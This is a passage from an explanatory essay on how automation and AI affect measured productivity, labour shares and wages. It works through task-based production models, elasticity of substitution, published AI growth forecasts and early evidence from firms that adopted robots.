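Automation can also raise the residual if a firm rents its technology. Suppose the AI subscription that replaces £100,000 of the furniture maker's clerical work costs £40,000. The firm's sales stay the same, its value added falls by 1% and its hours fall by 4.8%. With a labour weight of 0.65, its productivity rises by 2.2%. If the firm had instead bought a server and software to do the same work, its capital would have risen and the residual would have been lower. A shift from owning computers to renting them can therefore look like a productivity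 gain in the firms that rent.

Technology that works by changing the exponents may not appear in the residual either. *Disentangling neutral, directional, and complementarity effects of technological change* (Feder, 2025) split growth in 32 rich countries from 1994 to 2019 using a more flexible production function. The equivalent of Solow's residual contributed little and was often negative, while changes in the exponents made the largest positive contribution in nearly every country. The calculation assumes competitive markets for labour and capital, so it attributes to technology any part of the fall in labour shares that rising markups caused.

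The residual can still help to test large claims. US output per hour has grown one percentage point a year faster since 2023 than it did between 2005 and 2022, and on Li's figures adjusted productivity accounts for only 0.2 points of that. Anyone who thinks AI has already raised productivity by one point a year has to explain what hid or offset the other 0.8 points. Li also found that, of the four industries with the highest AI adoption (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services has increased its contribution to growth by more than other industries have.

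Even there, the extra growth could have come from AI, from a recovery in demand or from something else in the same years, and the residual would be the same in each case. Separating these causes requires comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't.

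## How automation changes the exponents

To work out how much output automation adds by changing the weights on labour and capital, economists need a model that links the capital exponent to the tasks machines do. Growth accounting doesn't measure this effect.

### Output as a combination of tasks

The economist Joseph Zeira published such a model in 1998, and *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, gives a simple version. In this version, an hour of labour produces one unit of a task, and one unit of capital can produce the same amount once the task is automated.

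Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 33 done by machines and 67 by people. Output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of the tasks, so 1% more of any one task adds 0.01% to output, and output is zero if nobody does one of them. Each task has diminishing returns, so it's best to spread the capital evenly over the 33 automated tasks and the labour evenly over the other 67. This gives

Y = A × (K/α)^α × (L/(1 − α))^(1 − α)

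where α is the fraction of tasks that capital does, in this case 0.33. (A also absorbs a constant for the number of tasks, which stays the same when a task passes from people to machines.) If α never changes, the two divisors are constants as well, and this is the ordinary Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of 0.33 and 0.67.

In this model, a labour weight of 0.67 means that people do two thirds of the work, if we count tasks by their importance to output. With competitive markets, firms spend the same amount on every task, so capital's share of income equals the fraction of tasks that are automated. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) use this result in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* to study how AI could affect government budgets in the European Union.

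### What one more automated task adds

In logarithms, the function is

ln Y = ln A + α ln(K/α) + (1 − α) ln(L/(1 − α))

If α rises slightly while K, L and A stay the same, ln Y changes by

ln(K/α) − ln(L/(1 − α))

per unit of α. Let w be the cost of having people do one unit of a task and r the cost of having capital do it. With competitive markets these equal the marginal products, (1 − α)Y/L and αY/K. So K/α is Y/r, L/(1 − α) is Y/w, and the expression simplifies to

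ln(w/r)

The gain from automating a little more therefore depends only on how much cheaper capital is than labour at the task. If capital costs a sixth as much, the money firms spent on labour now buys six times as much of the task. The task has a weight of 1%, so output rises by about 1% × ln 6, or 1.8%. If capital and labour cost the same, automating the task adds nothing to output.

Suppose the economy has three units of capital and one of labour, and automates seven more tasks:

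| | 33 tasks automated | 40 tasks automated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.71 | 3.04 | +12% |
| Labour share | 67% | 60% | −10% |
| Wage (w) | 1.815 | 1.825 | +0.5% |
| Cost of a unit of capital (r) | 0.30 | 0.41 | +36% |

At the start, labour costs 6.1 times as much as capital for the same work, so each percentage point of automation adds 1.8% to output. By the end, capital is scarcer because it is spread over more tasks, so labour costs only 4.5 times as much and another point would add 1.5%.

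Standard growth accounting would put the whole 12% in the residual, because neither input grew. None of automation's effect would appear as capital's contribution.

### Units of capital

Aghion and colleagues write the function in its plain form, A × K^α × L^(1 − α), and say this is correct "up to an unimportant constant". The constant comes from the two divisors, and it is unimportant only while α stays the same. In the example, raising α increases the constant by 4%, so the plain form, which omits it, gives a gain of 8% instead of 12%.

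Units cause a much bigger error. In the plain form, raising α changes ln Y by ln(K/L) per unit of α, and K/L is a number of pounds per hour. The furniture maker has £100 of capital for each hour of work. If we raise its capital exponent by 0.07 and keep A the same, the plain form gives these results:

| Unit of capital | Capital per hour | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Pence | 10,000 | +91% |
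| Pounds | 100 | +38% |
| Thousands of pounds | 0.1 | −15% |

These figures are meaningless because they depend on the unit used to measure capital. When α is fixed, the unit doesn't matter, because switching from pounds to pence only rescales A. In a regression that gives adopters their own capital exponent, their separate productivity term adjusts to cancel the effect of the unit. But when a forecaster raises α and leaves A unchanged, nothing cancels that effect.

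The task model avoids the problem by counting capital in amounts that do as much of a task as one hour of labour. A real firm's accounts don't contain the information needed to do this. The furniture maker pays £26 for an hour of work and £14 for a year's use of £100 of machinery. If £50 of machinery can replace one hour of work a year at the next task, the machinery costs £7 against £26 for labour, and moving 1% of all tasks to machines raises output by 1.3%. If it takes £150 of machinery, the machinery costs £21 and the gain is only 0.2%. The firm's wages, profits, hours and capital stock are the same in both cases, so we have to study the tasks to find out how much automation saves.

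### Displacement and the productivity gain

The wage in this model is the labour share multiplied by output per hour. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose version of the task model most later studies use, therefore separate two effects of automation on pay. Machines take over tasks, which lowers labour's share of output (the displacement effect), but output rises because the tasks cost less (the productivity effect). In the 100-task economy, displacement lowers the wage by 10% and higher productivity raises it by 12%, so the wage rises by 0.5% overall.

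This close result is partly luck. If the total amount of capital is fixed, automating slightly more raises the wage only if

ln(w/r) > 1/(1 − α)

With α at 0.33, automating a task raises the wage only if a machine can do the task for less than about 22% of what labour costs. Few real technologies save that much. If the machine saves 27%, automating one more point of tasks raises output by 0.3% but lowers the labour share by 1.5% and the wage by 1.2%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technology that displaces people for little gain in productivity "so-so" automation.

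The result reverses if firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant price. Because the price of capital can't rise, competition passes the whole saving on to workers. The same 27% saving then raises the wage by ln(w/r)/(1 − α), or about 0.5% for each percentage point of tasks automated. So whether automation raises or lowers pay can depend more on the supply of capital than on the technology.

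Bastani and colleagues get both results from one model of the EU. In their main scenario, capital takes over another 5% of tasks in private firms and 2.5% in public services, and each newly automated task initially costs 20% less. With capital available at a constant world price, wages rise and output grows by 12%. With a fixed capital stock, wages fall and the effects are smaller. The cost saving alone would add only about 1% to output, so nearly all of the 12% comes from the additional capital that automation attracts. If public services grow in line with demand, budget deficits rise by nearly 1% of value added, mostly because income shifts towards capital, which European governments tax less heavily than labour.

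Over a longer period, new tasks that only people can do, such as maintaining the machines, may also appear, which raises the labour weight again. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement.

### Can a falling labour share raise wages?

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that the labour share in rich countries is above the level that maximises wages. They prove that, with competitive markets and constant returns to scale, this level depends only on capital per hour of work. In the task model, with three units of capital per unit of labour, the wage peaks at a labour share of about 62%. Automation that lowers the share from 67% to 62% raises the wage, and further automation reduces it.

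They then estimated whether the labour share in twelve industrialised countries was above or below the level that would maximise wages, using American data for 1954–2019 and shorter series for the others. It was above that level in all twelve. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share was associated with a 2.4% higher wage, and the declining share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth over the period.

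The theorem is sound, but the estimates have the units problem. Autor and Kausik measure capital per hour in dollars or euros and change the labour share while keeping productivity constant, which is the same step as raising α in the plain form. Their function is more general than Cobb-Douglas, but their American estimate of the elasticity of substitution is 0.92, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. Near that value, a 1% fall in the labour share raises the wage by about

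(labour share × ln(K/L) − 1)%

For an economy with a labour share of 0.6 and $200 of capital per hour, this gives a 2.2% rise in the wage. Recording the same capital as 0.2 thousand dollars gives a 2.0% fall. The figure of 16% would be meaningful only if one dollar of capital did as much of a task as one hour of labour.

Autor and Kausik also assume that technology or investment caused the labour share to fall. They acknowledge that a fall caused by market power would lower wages directly.

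### Acemoglu's forecast

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), a widely cited forecast first released in 2024, used task-level savings to estimate how much AI would raise productivity over ten years. The calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, by which total productivity rises by the affected tasks' share of GDP multiplied by their average saving when those tasks become slightly cheaper. The rule for automating one more task follows the same logic, because ln(w/r) is close to the percentage saving when the saving is small.

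About 20% of tasks by value were exposed to AI, meaning that it could do them or greatly speed them up. Using AI would pay in 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Studies of staff using AI suggested an average labour saving of 27%. But labour is only 57% of the cost of these tasks, so the tasks become about 15% cheaper overall. The result is

0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

or about 0.7% over the whole decade, which is 0.07% a year.

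The 0.7% productivity gain is the same whether AI replaces people in these tasks or helps them work faster, but the exponents change only if it replaces them. If capital took over 4.6% of people's tasks at a 27% saving, the labour weight would fall from 0.57 to about 0.54. In the task model, the wage would then fall by 4% if the amount of capital is fixed, or rise by 1.5% if capital is available at a constant price.

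The formula uses the fall in cost, which studies of AI tools don't always measure. If an assistant lets staff handle 27% more calls an hour, the labour cost of each call falls by only 21%. Using 27% in the formula would overstate the gain by more than a quarter.

### Higher forecasts from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got a result about ten times as large:

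| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | Based on the abilities jobs require, not their tasks |
| Exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | Computing costs fall by 22% a year |
| Labour saving | 27% | 40% | Includes a study of programmers |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% | None |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | |

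The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a page where readers can enter their own values, lists Acemoglu's labour share as 53.5%. This share lowers the gain slightly, to 0.66%.

Aghion and Bunel are more convincing on the share of tasks where AI is cost-effective. The 23% comes from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues, which looked at computer vision (the use of AI to interpret images) at the prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if costs fell by around 20% a year, AI would be cost-effective in about half of the exposed tasks after ten years, and if they fell by 50% a year, in about 80%.

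Exposure is the largest source of disagreement, and the case is weaker here. The 60% comes from a 2023 study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, which defined exposure more broadly than the studies that found 18.5% or 20%. The broader definition probably includes tasks where AI helps less, but Aghion and Bunel multiply the 60% by savings of 40%, which researchers measured on tasks that suited AI well, such as writing and programming. Aghion and Bunel also treat a share of tasks as if it were a share of GDP.

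They gave a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with 0.68 as their central estimate. As a check, they compared AI with earlier technologies: productivity will grow by an extra 1.3 points a year if AI matches the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and by an extra 0.8 points if it matches that of computers in the United States around 2000. These two figures aren't directly comparable with 0.68 because they measure growth in output per hour, which includes the effect of extra capital.

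All the studies of labour savings behind these two forecasts date from 2023. AI systems can now do many tasks that the tools of that time couldn't, so 4.6% is probably too low, although firms may take years to put the new systems to use.

Later forecasts vary even more. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) uses projections for 65 American industries to estimate that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. The gains were largest in knowledge-intensive services.

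*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, gives three scenarios to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. According to the MIT Stone Center, the paper's figures imply that AI adds 0.12, 0.51 or 2.10 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks by value, and firms use it in 60% of the cases where they could.

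GDP in 2030 is higher than it would be without AI by 1.6%, 8.3% or 32%. These gains are more than twice the cumulative gains in productivity, largely because automation makes additional capital worthwhile. In the extreme scenario labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5% lower than without AI, but pay in all other jobs is 34% higher, because the model leaves physical work to people and AI makes that work more valuable. (The model also makes tasks harder to substitute for one another than Cobb-Douglas does.)

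The same few inputs can therefore produce anything from a barely measurable effect to a transformation of the economy. We can use the formula to find out what two forecasters disagree about, but not which of them is right.

### Why the capital exponent stayed stable

If α is the fraction of tasks that machines do, it should have risen steadily since the Industrial Revolution. Aghion and colleagues note that growth should also have sped up, because a 1% rise in productivity eventually raises output per worker by 1/(1 − α)%. If productivity grows by 1% a year, output per worker grows by 1.5% a year when machines do a third of tasks and by 2% when they do half. But in 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed steady growth and steady income shares among the basic facts of modern economies, and both held for most of the twentieth century.

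Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that α stayed roughly constant because people kept creating new tasks as machines took over old ones. For example, a country that automates weaving may later employ software engineers and physiotherapists. This explanation requires new tasks to appear about as fast as automation removes old ones, and it isn't obvious why the two rates should have matched for so long.

Aghion and colleagues rely instead on William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farms produce far more food than they did a century ago, but food has become so cheap that we spend a smaller part of our income on it. If automated tasks become cheap in the same way, capital's share of income can stay constant even as machines take over nearly all tasks. This requires an elasticity of substitution between tasks of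 less than 1, so it can't happen in the Cobb-Douglas task model, where each task's share of spending is fixed.

A third explanation keeps the Cobb-Douglas function. Drozd, Taschereau-Dumouchel and Tavares (2022), in *Understanding Growth Through Automation*, assume that a product requires a fixed amount of every task, and that some tasks need much more machinery than others. Firms automate the tasks that need the least machinery and stop where a machine would cost as much as a person. When machines improve at every task, firms automate more tasks, which raises capital's share of costs, but the tasks already automated also get cheaper, which lowers it.

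Suppose a product costs £100, of which £67 is labour and £33 is machinery, and machines become twice as productive at every task. The tasks that machines already did now cost £16.50. Machines also take over about a fifth of people's tasks, which cuts the labour bill to £53 and adds £10 to the cost of machinery. The total cost falls to about £79.50, and labour is still two thirds of it.

The two changes cancel exactly only if the machinery needed for different tasks follows a power law, in which each doubling of machines' productivity removes the same percentage of people's remaining tasks. The whole economy then has a Cobb-Douglas production function with a constant α, even as machines do more of the tasks. Power laws are common in economics and nature, but there is no direct evidence that tasks follow one.

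Drozd and colleagues also suggest why the labour share may have started to fall. Adding a computer chip and some code to a machine has a fixed cost, so it is worthwhile mainly for complex tasks that would otherwise need a lot of machinery. Such progress makes the next tasks cheaper to automate but does little for the tasks that machines already do, so labour's share falls. Their evidence for this part of the theory is anecdotal.

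Which firms automate may also matter. In the model in *Automation, Growth and Factor Shares* (Martinez, 2019), the least productive firms that can stay in business determine the wage. If the least automated firms catch up, wages rise faster than average output, so the labour share rises, but it falls if the most automated firms move further ahead.

A stable labour share is consistent with all of these explanations, so it can't show which is right. But forecasts of AI's effect depend heavily on which one is used. In Zeira's model, α is the fraction of tasks that machines do, so a forecaster who expects AI to take over another 7% of tasks would raise α by 0.07. In the model of Drozd and colleagues, machines could take over those tasks without changing α, and the gain would come from more productive capital.

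### Measuring how automated an industry is

Nobody counts automated tasks, so most studies use the number of industrial robots instead, which leaves out other machines and software. Nakamura, Nakamura and Moriwaki (2025), in *Measuring the Degree of Automation*, tried to infer the fraction of automated tasks from output and capital per worker. In their model, firms automate until a machine and a person cost the same at the last automated task. When capital becomes cheaper relative to labour, firms use more of it per worker and automate more tasks. If we know the shape of the production function, we can therefore calculate the fraction of automated tasks from capital per worker.

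Estimates of a CES function, the more general form of Cobb-Douglas, for 54 Japanese manufacturing industries show that the average degree of automation rose only from 0.411 in 1994 to 0.428 in 2020. In industries that invested heavily, it rose from 0.407 to 0.454. Industries with more robots, information technology and research spending were more automated.

The last result follows partly from the method, because robots and computers are capital, and in this model more capital per worker always means more automation.

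The level is also doubtful, because it depends on whether the elasticity of substitution is above or below 1. They estimated the elasticity at 1.1, which in their model makes the degree of automation equal to capital's share of income. If the elasticity is below 1, the degree of automation equals labour's share instead, so the same industries would come out nearer 0.6 than 0.4. An estimate of 0.95 isn't very different from 1.1, and Martinez notes that most studies have found values below 1.

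Martinez measured tasks more directly, by combining American census data on occupations with detailed descriptions of the work in each one. These data don't rely on income shares. With the data for 1972 to 2010, the model reproduced more than half of the fall in the labour share in American manufacturing. This supports the idea that automation changed the exponents there, although the model was fitted to the same labour shares it was meant to explain.

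## When labour and capital are not Cobb-Douglas substitutes

A Cobb-Douglas function assumes that when labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to capital, firms use 10% more capital per hour of work. The second percentage divided by the first is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Cobb-Douglas fixes at 1. If the true value is 0.5, firms use only about 5% more capital per hour, because machines are a poor replacement for people. If it is 2, they use about 20% more. The value of σ makes little difference when a firm buys a few extra machines, but it can determine the result of a forecast in which AI becomes far cheaper than people at many tasks.

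### The CES function

To allow other values of σ, economists use the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A × [a × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

K and L are measured relative to their starting amounts, so both begin at 1, and a is the capital exponent at that point. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, A × K^a × L^(1 − a). As σ approaches zero, production needs labour and capital in a fixed ratio, such as one driver per van.

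With competitive markets, the two inputs divide income as follows:

capital income ÷ labour income = (a ÷ (1 − a)) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

At σ = 1 the power is zero, so the income shares stay the same however much capital a country accumulates. At σ = 0.5 the power is −1. Doubling capital per hour then halves capital's income relative to labour's, because the return on each machine falls by three quarters relative to the wage. At σ = 2, the same doubling raises capital's relative income by 41%. Capital deepening therefore raises the labour share if σ is below 1 and lowers it if σ is above 1.

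Suppose capital and labour start with equal weights, and only capital grows:

| Capital | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | +4.8% | +4.9% | +4.9% |
| 2 times | 1.33 times | 1.41 times | 1.46 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |

At σ = 0.5, output can at most double, however many machines the economy adds, because labour runs short. When capital grows tenfold, the capital exponent, which is the percentage increase in output from 1% more capital, falls from 0.50 to 0.09. At σ = 2, it would rise to 0.76.

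### Small changes and large ones

The first row of the table is nearly the same for all three values of σ. If only capital changes, the CES function is approximately

ln Y = ln A + a ln K + ½ × a(1 − a) × ((σ − 1)/σ) × (ln K)²

Without the last term, this is Cobb-Douglas, so the last term is the error from assuming that σ is 1. It grows with the square of the log change in capital. For 10% more capital, (ln K)² is 0.009. For ten times as much capital, it is 5.3, nearly 600 times larger, but the approximation itself is no longer accurate for a change that large.

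The warehouse that bought sorting machines falls between these cases. Its capital rose by 60% and its hours fell by 10%. With an initial capital exponent of 0.35, these changes raise output by 10% at σ = 1 but by only 6% at σ = 0.5. The unexplained part of the warehouse's growth is therefore 0.20 in logarithms instead of 0.17.

Growth accounting can get close to the right answer without an estimate of σ. At σ = 0.5, capital's share of the warehouse's income would fall from 35% to 23%. Using the average of the two shares gives an input contribution of 6.4%, compared with the exact figure of 6.3%. Markups would still distort the result. Forecasting is harder because nobody can observe future shares, and a Cobb-Douglas forecast assumes they will equal today's.

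### Estimates of σ

In 2014, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated σ at about 1.25 by comparing countries. They found that the labour share had fallen more where the price of investment goods, such as computers and machinery, had fallen faster. Cheaper machines can reduce the labour share only if σ is above 1. For example, if the cost of capital falls by 25% relative to wages, a labour share of 65% drops to about 63% at σ = 1.25 but rises to about 68% at σ = 0.6. They concluded that cheaper investment goods explained roughly half of the worldwide decline in the labour share.

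Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval reached the opposite conclusion in 2021, using records of American manufacturing plants in places with different wages. Plants in high-wage areas used more capital per worker, but not enough to offset the wage difference. When wages rise, labour-intensive plants also have to raise their prices most, and they lose sales to more automated rivals. The σ for manufacturing as a whole is therefore a weighted average of the plants' own σ and the elasticity of demand, with more weight on demand if plants differ greatly in how much capital they use. If the plants' σ is 0.4, the elasticity of demand is 3 and demand has a weight of 10%, the result is 0.66. Oberfield and Raval's estimates for manufacturing were between 0.5 and 0.7. If they are right, cheaper machines alone would have raised the labour share, so its fall must have another cause, such as automation or markups.

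A 2022 meta-analysis by Sebastian Gechert and co-authors collected 3,186 estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the value of 1 that Cobb-Douglas assumes, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two choices of method. Publication bias arises here because σ can't be negative, so researchers with imprecise data will probably discard an estimate of −0.4 but may publish one that is far too high, such as 1.8. The two choices of method, relying on differences between countries and leaving out the equation for how much capital firms want, also tended to produce higher estimates.

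Part of the disagreement is about what caused wages, capital and income shares to change. Suppose capital per hour doubles over thirty years and the labour share stays at 65%. If technology improved both inputs equally, σ must be 1. But σ could also be 0.5 if new technology made each hour of work twice as effective, because capital per unit of effective labour would then be unchanged. The national accounts are the same in both cases, so economists need a difference in wages or capital costs that is unrelated to technology. Local wages are a better source of such differences than trends across countries, where trade, markups and technology were all changing at once. However, high-wage areas may also attract different kinds of plants.

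The studies also measure substitution over different periods and for different groups of firms. A plant that can't replace its staff with machines this year may be able to when it next rebuilds its production line. I put more weight on the estimates below 1 for capital and labour in general, but they are based on earlier kinds of machinery and may not apply to AI.

### When technology changes σ

New technology can also change how easily capital replaces labour. Feder, whose growth accounting for 32 rich countries attributed most of technology's contribution to changes in the exponents, also allowed σ to change from year to year. The method calculates GDP from a CES function three times, first with productivity fixed at its starting level, then with the direction of technological change also fixed, and finally with σ fixed as well. Comparing the results separates technology's contribution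 into productivity, direction and substitution effects.

The substitution effect was usually smaller than the direction effect, but it was substantial in Canada, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and it was growing in Australia, Japan and the United States. A change in σ can raise output even without additional capital or labour. In the economy with ten times its original capital, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 would increase output from 1.8 to 3.2 times its original level, because the abundant machines could do more of the work. If capital and labour were both at their original levels, the same change would add nothing. The size of the substitution effect therefore depends on the baseline the economist uses to measure capital and labour.

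### Tasks as weak links

A worker and a machine may be interchangeable within a task even if the tasks themselves are poor substitutes for each other. A robot can paint a car door as well as a person can, but no amount of painting makes up for a missing engine. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built their forecast on this distinction. Their production function is

Y = Z × [sum over tasks of (weight × task output^((σ − 1)/σ))]^(σ/(σ − 1))

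task output = machine productivity × capital + human productivity × labour

Z is general productivity, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They set σ at 0.3 and argue that estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are an upper limit for it, because firms that face higher wages can also automate more tasks.

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a fraction s of all costs. With σ below 1, these tasks drop out of the sum, and output is multiplied by

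(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks with infinitely productive machines | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of costs) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

At σ = 1, both gains would be infinite, so a Cobb-Douglas function with tasks as its inputs is useless for this question, although it works well for small savings.

The formula holds the output of all other tasks constant, so the 19% gain leaves out anything that people who used to do cognitive work would produce in other jobs. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the gain would be 48%. Some of the apparent limit on growth therefore comes from assuming that nobody changes jobs.

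Jones and Tonetti also support a σ below 1 with data on American businesses' spending on computers. Computing power has become far cheaper and more plentiful, yet computers' share of income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, the share should have grown. These figures come from a 2024 release, so they exclude the latest spending on AI data centres.

### Automation since 1950

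The task model also gives a different account of past growth. To measure how many tasks businesses had automated, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in different decades. By these estimates, machines did about a third of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Capital's share of income rose far less over the same period, from 35% to 42%.

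Automated tasks became cheaper, which held down capital's share, as Aghion and colleagues suggested. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, capital's share would have fallen almost to zero, and at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

In this model, firms switch a task to machines as soon as machines cost the same as workers, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, as the machines keep improving. The simpler task model gave an immediate gain of ln(w/r) because its machines were already much cheaper than workers when they took over. Both can happen, since some technologies improve gradually and others are much cheaper than workers from the start.

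The 87% figure falls to 57% at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134% at σ = 0.5, implying that productivity would have declined without further automation. It is even more sensitive to ChatGPT's history of automation. If tasks were automated at half the estimated rate, the advantage of machines would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### From weak links to a forecast

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A richer economy spends more on research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks and make the economy richer still. In the model, people improve at their tasks by only 0.5% a year. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output and that population grows by 1% a year, and they try two rates of progress for machines.

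If machines keep improving 3.6 points a year faster than people, as in private business since 1950, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, with an advantage of 9.5 points, growth is close to 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (An infinite income isn't a literal prediction. It means that growth keeps speeding up until the model breaks down.)

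Whether growth explodes when people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it depends on the strength of the feedback from research, which is approximately

(0.5% + x ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ 3%

where x is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and 3% is the growth rate of output. Growth explodes if the result is above 1. With x at 1.7%, as in private business, it is just below 1, and with x at 4%, as in the computer industry, it is about 2. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would lift the first figure to 1.3, so even the cautious forecast would eventually explode. In a January 2026 draft that used σ = 0.5, Jones and Tonetti put the gain in income by 2060 at 19% instead of 13%, though the drafts may differ in other ways too.

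The speed of automation is just as uncertain. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, gives 13% growth by 2040 as the paper's fastest scenario, a figure that apparently comes from a later version. Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to happen earlier. The historical data can't settle how fast automation will happen, because they cover machines that took decades to spread from one task to the next.

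### AI systems with a fixed cost

In the models so far, the economist chooses σ. In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, a London School of Economics working paper from October 2026, Lashkari, Li and colleagues instead derive σ between labour and AI from the cost of adopting AI. Their production function combines tasks, and automating a task has a fixed cost, for training or adapting an AI system, and a cost for each use.

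For example, suppose a factory pays people £3 to inspect each part. An AI system costs £100,000 to set up and £1 per part after that, so it pays for itself only if the factory inspects more than 50,000 parts. A large factory will therefore buy the system, while a small one doing identical work won't.

Lashkari and colleagues applied their model to computer vision. They estimated its fixed and running costs from an experiment in which they adapted AI models to new tasks, then combined these estimates with American data for 2023 and recent estimates of how quickly computing prices are falling. They project that 23% of firms, employing 60% of workers, will use AI by 2035. Adopters would therefore average about five times as many staff as other firms. Differences in scale explain about 63% of the variation across tasks in AI's advantage over people.

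During the projection, σ falls from above 1 to below 1, and the labour share first falls and then recovers. A CES function implies this pattern as AI becomes cheaper. While σ is above 1, each cut in the price of AI shifts spending from labour to AI. Once σ is below 1, firms use more AI after a price cut but spend less on it relative to labour. A likely reason σ falls is that many firms automate in response to early price cuts, while later cuts mostly reduce the bills of firms that have already automated.

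A Cobb-Douglas function fitted halfway through this process might work well, because σ would be near 1 then, but it would miss both the fall in the labour share and its later recovery. But the projection covers only computer vision, so we can't infer from it whether the labour share of the whole economy will follow the same path.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues also combine tasks with a CES function in their scenarios for 2030, but set σ at 0.5. Jones co-wrote both papers, so their similarity isn't independent support for this structure. The value of 0.5 comes from earlier research that used an estimate of substitution between three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates for occupations are above 1.

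In the model, labour starts with 60% of income, and the supply of capital grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price. The scenarios differ mainly in these assumptions for 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in the cost of those tasks | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Part of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
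| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Resulting labour share** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Three effects together reduce the labour share to 45.2%. In the extreme scenario, AI replaces people in 27% of their tasks (90% of 30%). If nothing else changed, this would reduce the labour share from 60% to 43.8%. But the automated tasks also become cheaper, and because σ is below 1, buyers spend a smaller share of their income on them and more on the tasks people still do. This raises the labour share to about 49%. Automation also increases demand for capital, which raises its rental price. With σ below 1, the higher price increases spending on capital, and the labour share falls to about 45%.

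A Cobb-Douglas version would leave out the last two steps and stop at 43.8%, only slightly below the published result. Its output forecast would also be fairly close. If everyone stayed employed, GDP would be 43% above its path without AI in the CES model, and 50% above it with σ set to 1. (The published gain is 32%, because many people lose their jobs and take time to find new ones.) Assumptions about how many tasks AI takes over therefore matter more here than σ. The cost of the affected tasks falls by only about half, whereas σ is so important in Jones and Tonetti's example because the machines are infinitely productive.

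The step that brings the labour share back up to 49% depends on the questionable assumption that σ is 0.5 both between different tasks and between two performances of the same task. If AI reviews one contract for £50 and a lawyer reviews a similar one for £110, the model treats the two reviews as complements, so clients keep paying for many of the lawyer's reviews. In practice, many clients would probably switch to the cheaper service. A higher σ within each task would move more spending to AI and reduce labour's share.

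The model also leaves out improvements to machines that do tasks already automated before 2024. With σ below 1, such improvements would raise the labour share, as they did in Jones and Tonetti's account of the period since 1950. In the years to 2030 this effect is probably small compared with that of automating 27% of people's tasks, but over several decades it could offset much of the fall in the labour share.

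## What firms' records show after they adopt robots or AI

Forecasts of automation's effect depend on assumptions about how much it saves and how easily machines replace people. Many firms have already automated, so economists can also study how their output, staff and labour shares changed afterwards. Most of these studies cover industrial robots, which manufacturers have used for decades. Studies of AI are newer, with mixed findings on whether it has raised productivity yet.

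### Adopters were already doing well

*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) uses an annual survey that covered about 5,500 Spanish manufacturers between 1990 and 2016 and included a question about robot use every four years. Firms that introduced robots between 1990 and 1998 increased their staff by more than 50% over the next eighteen years, while firms that never used robots cut theirs by more than 20%.

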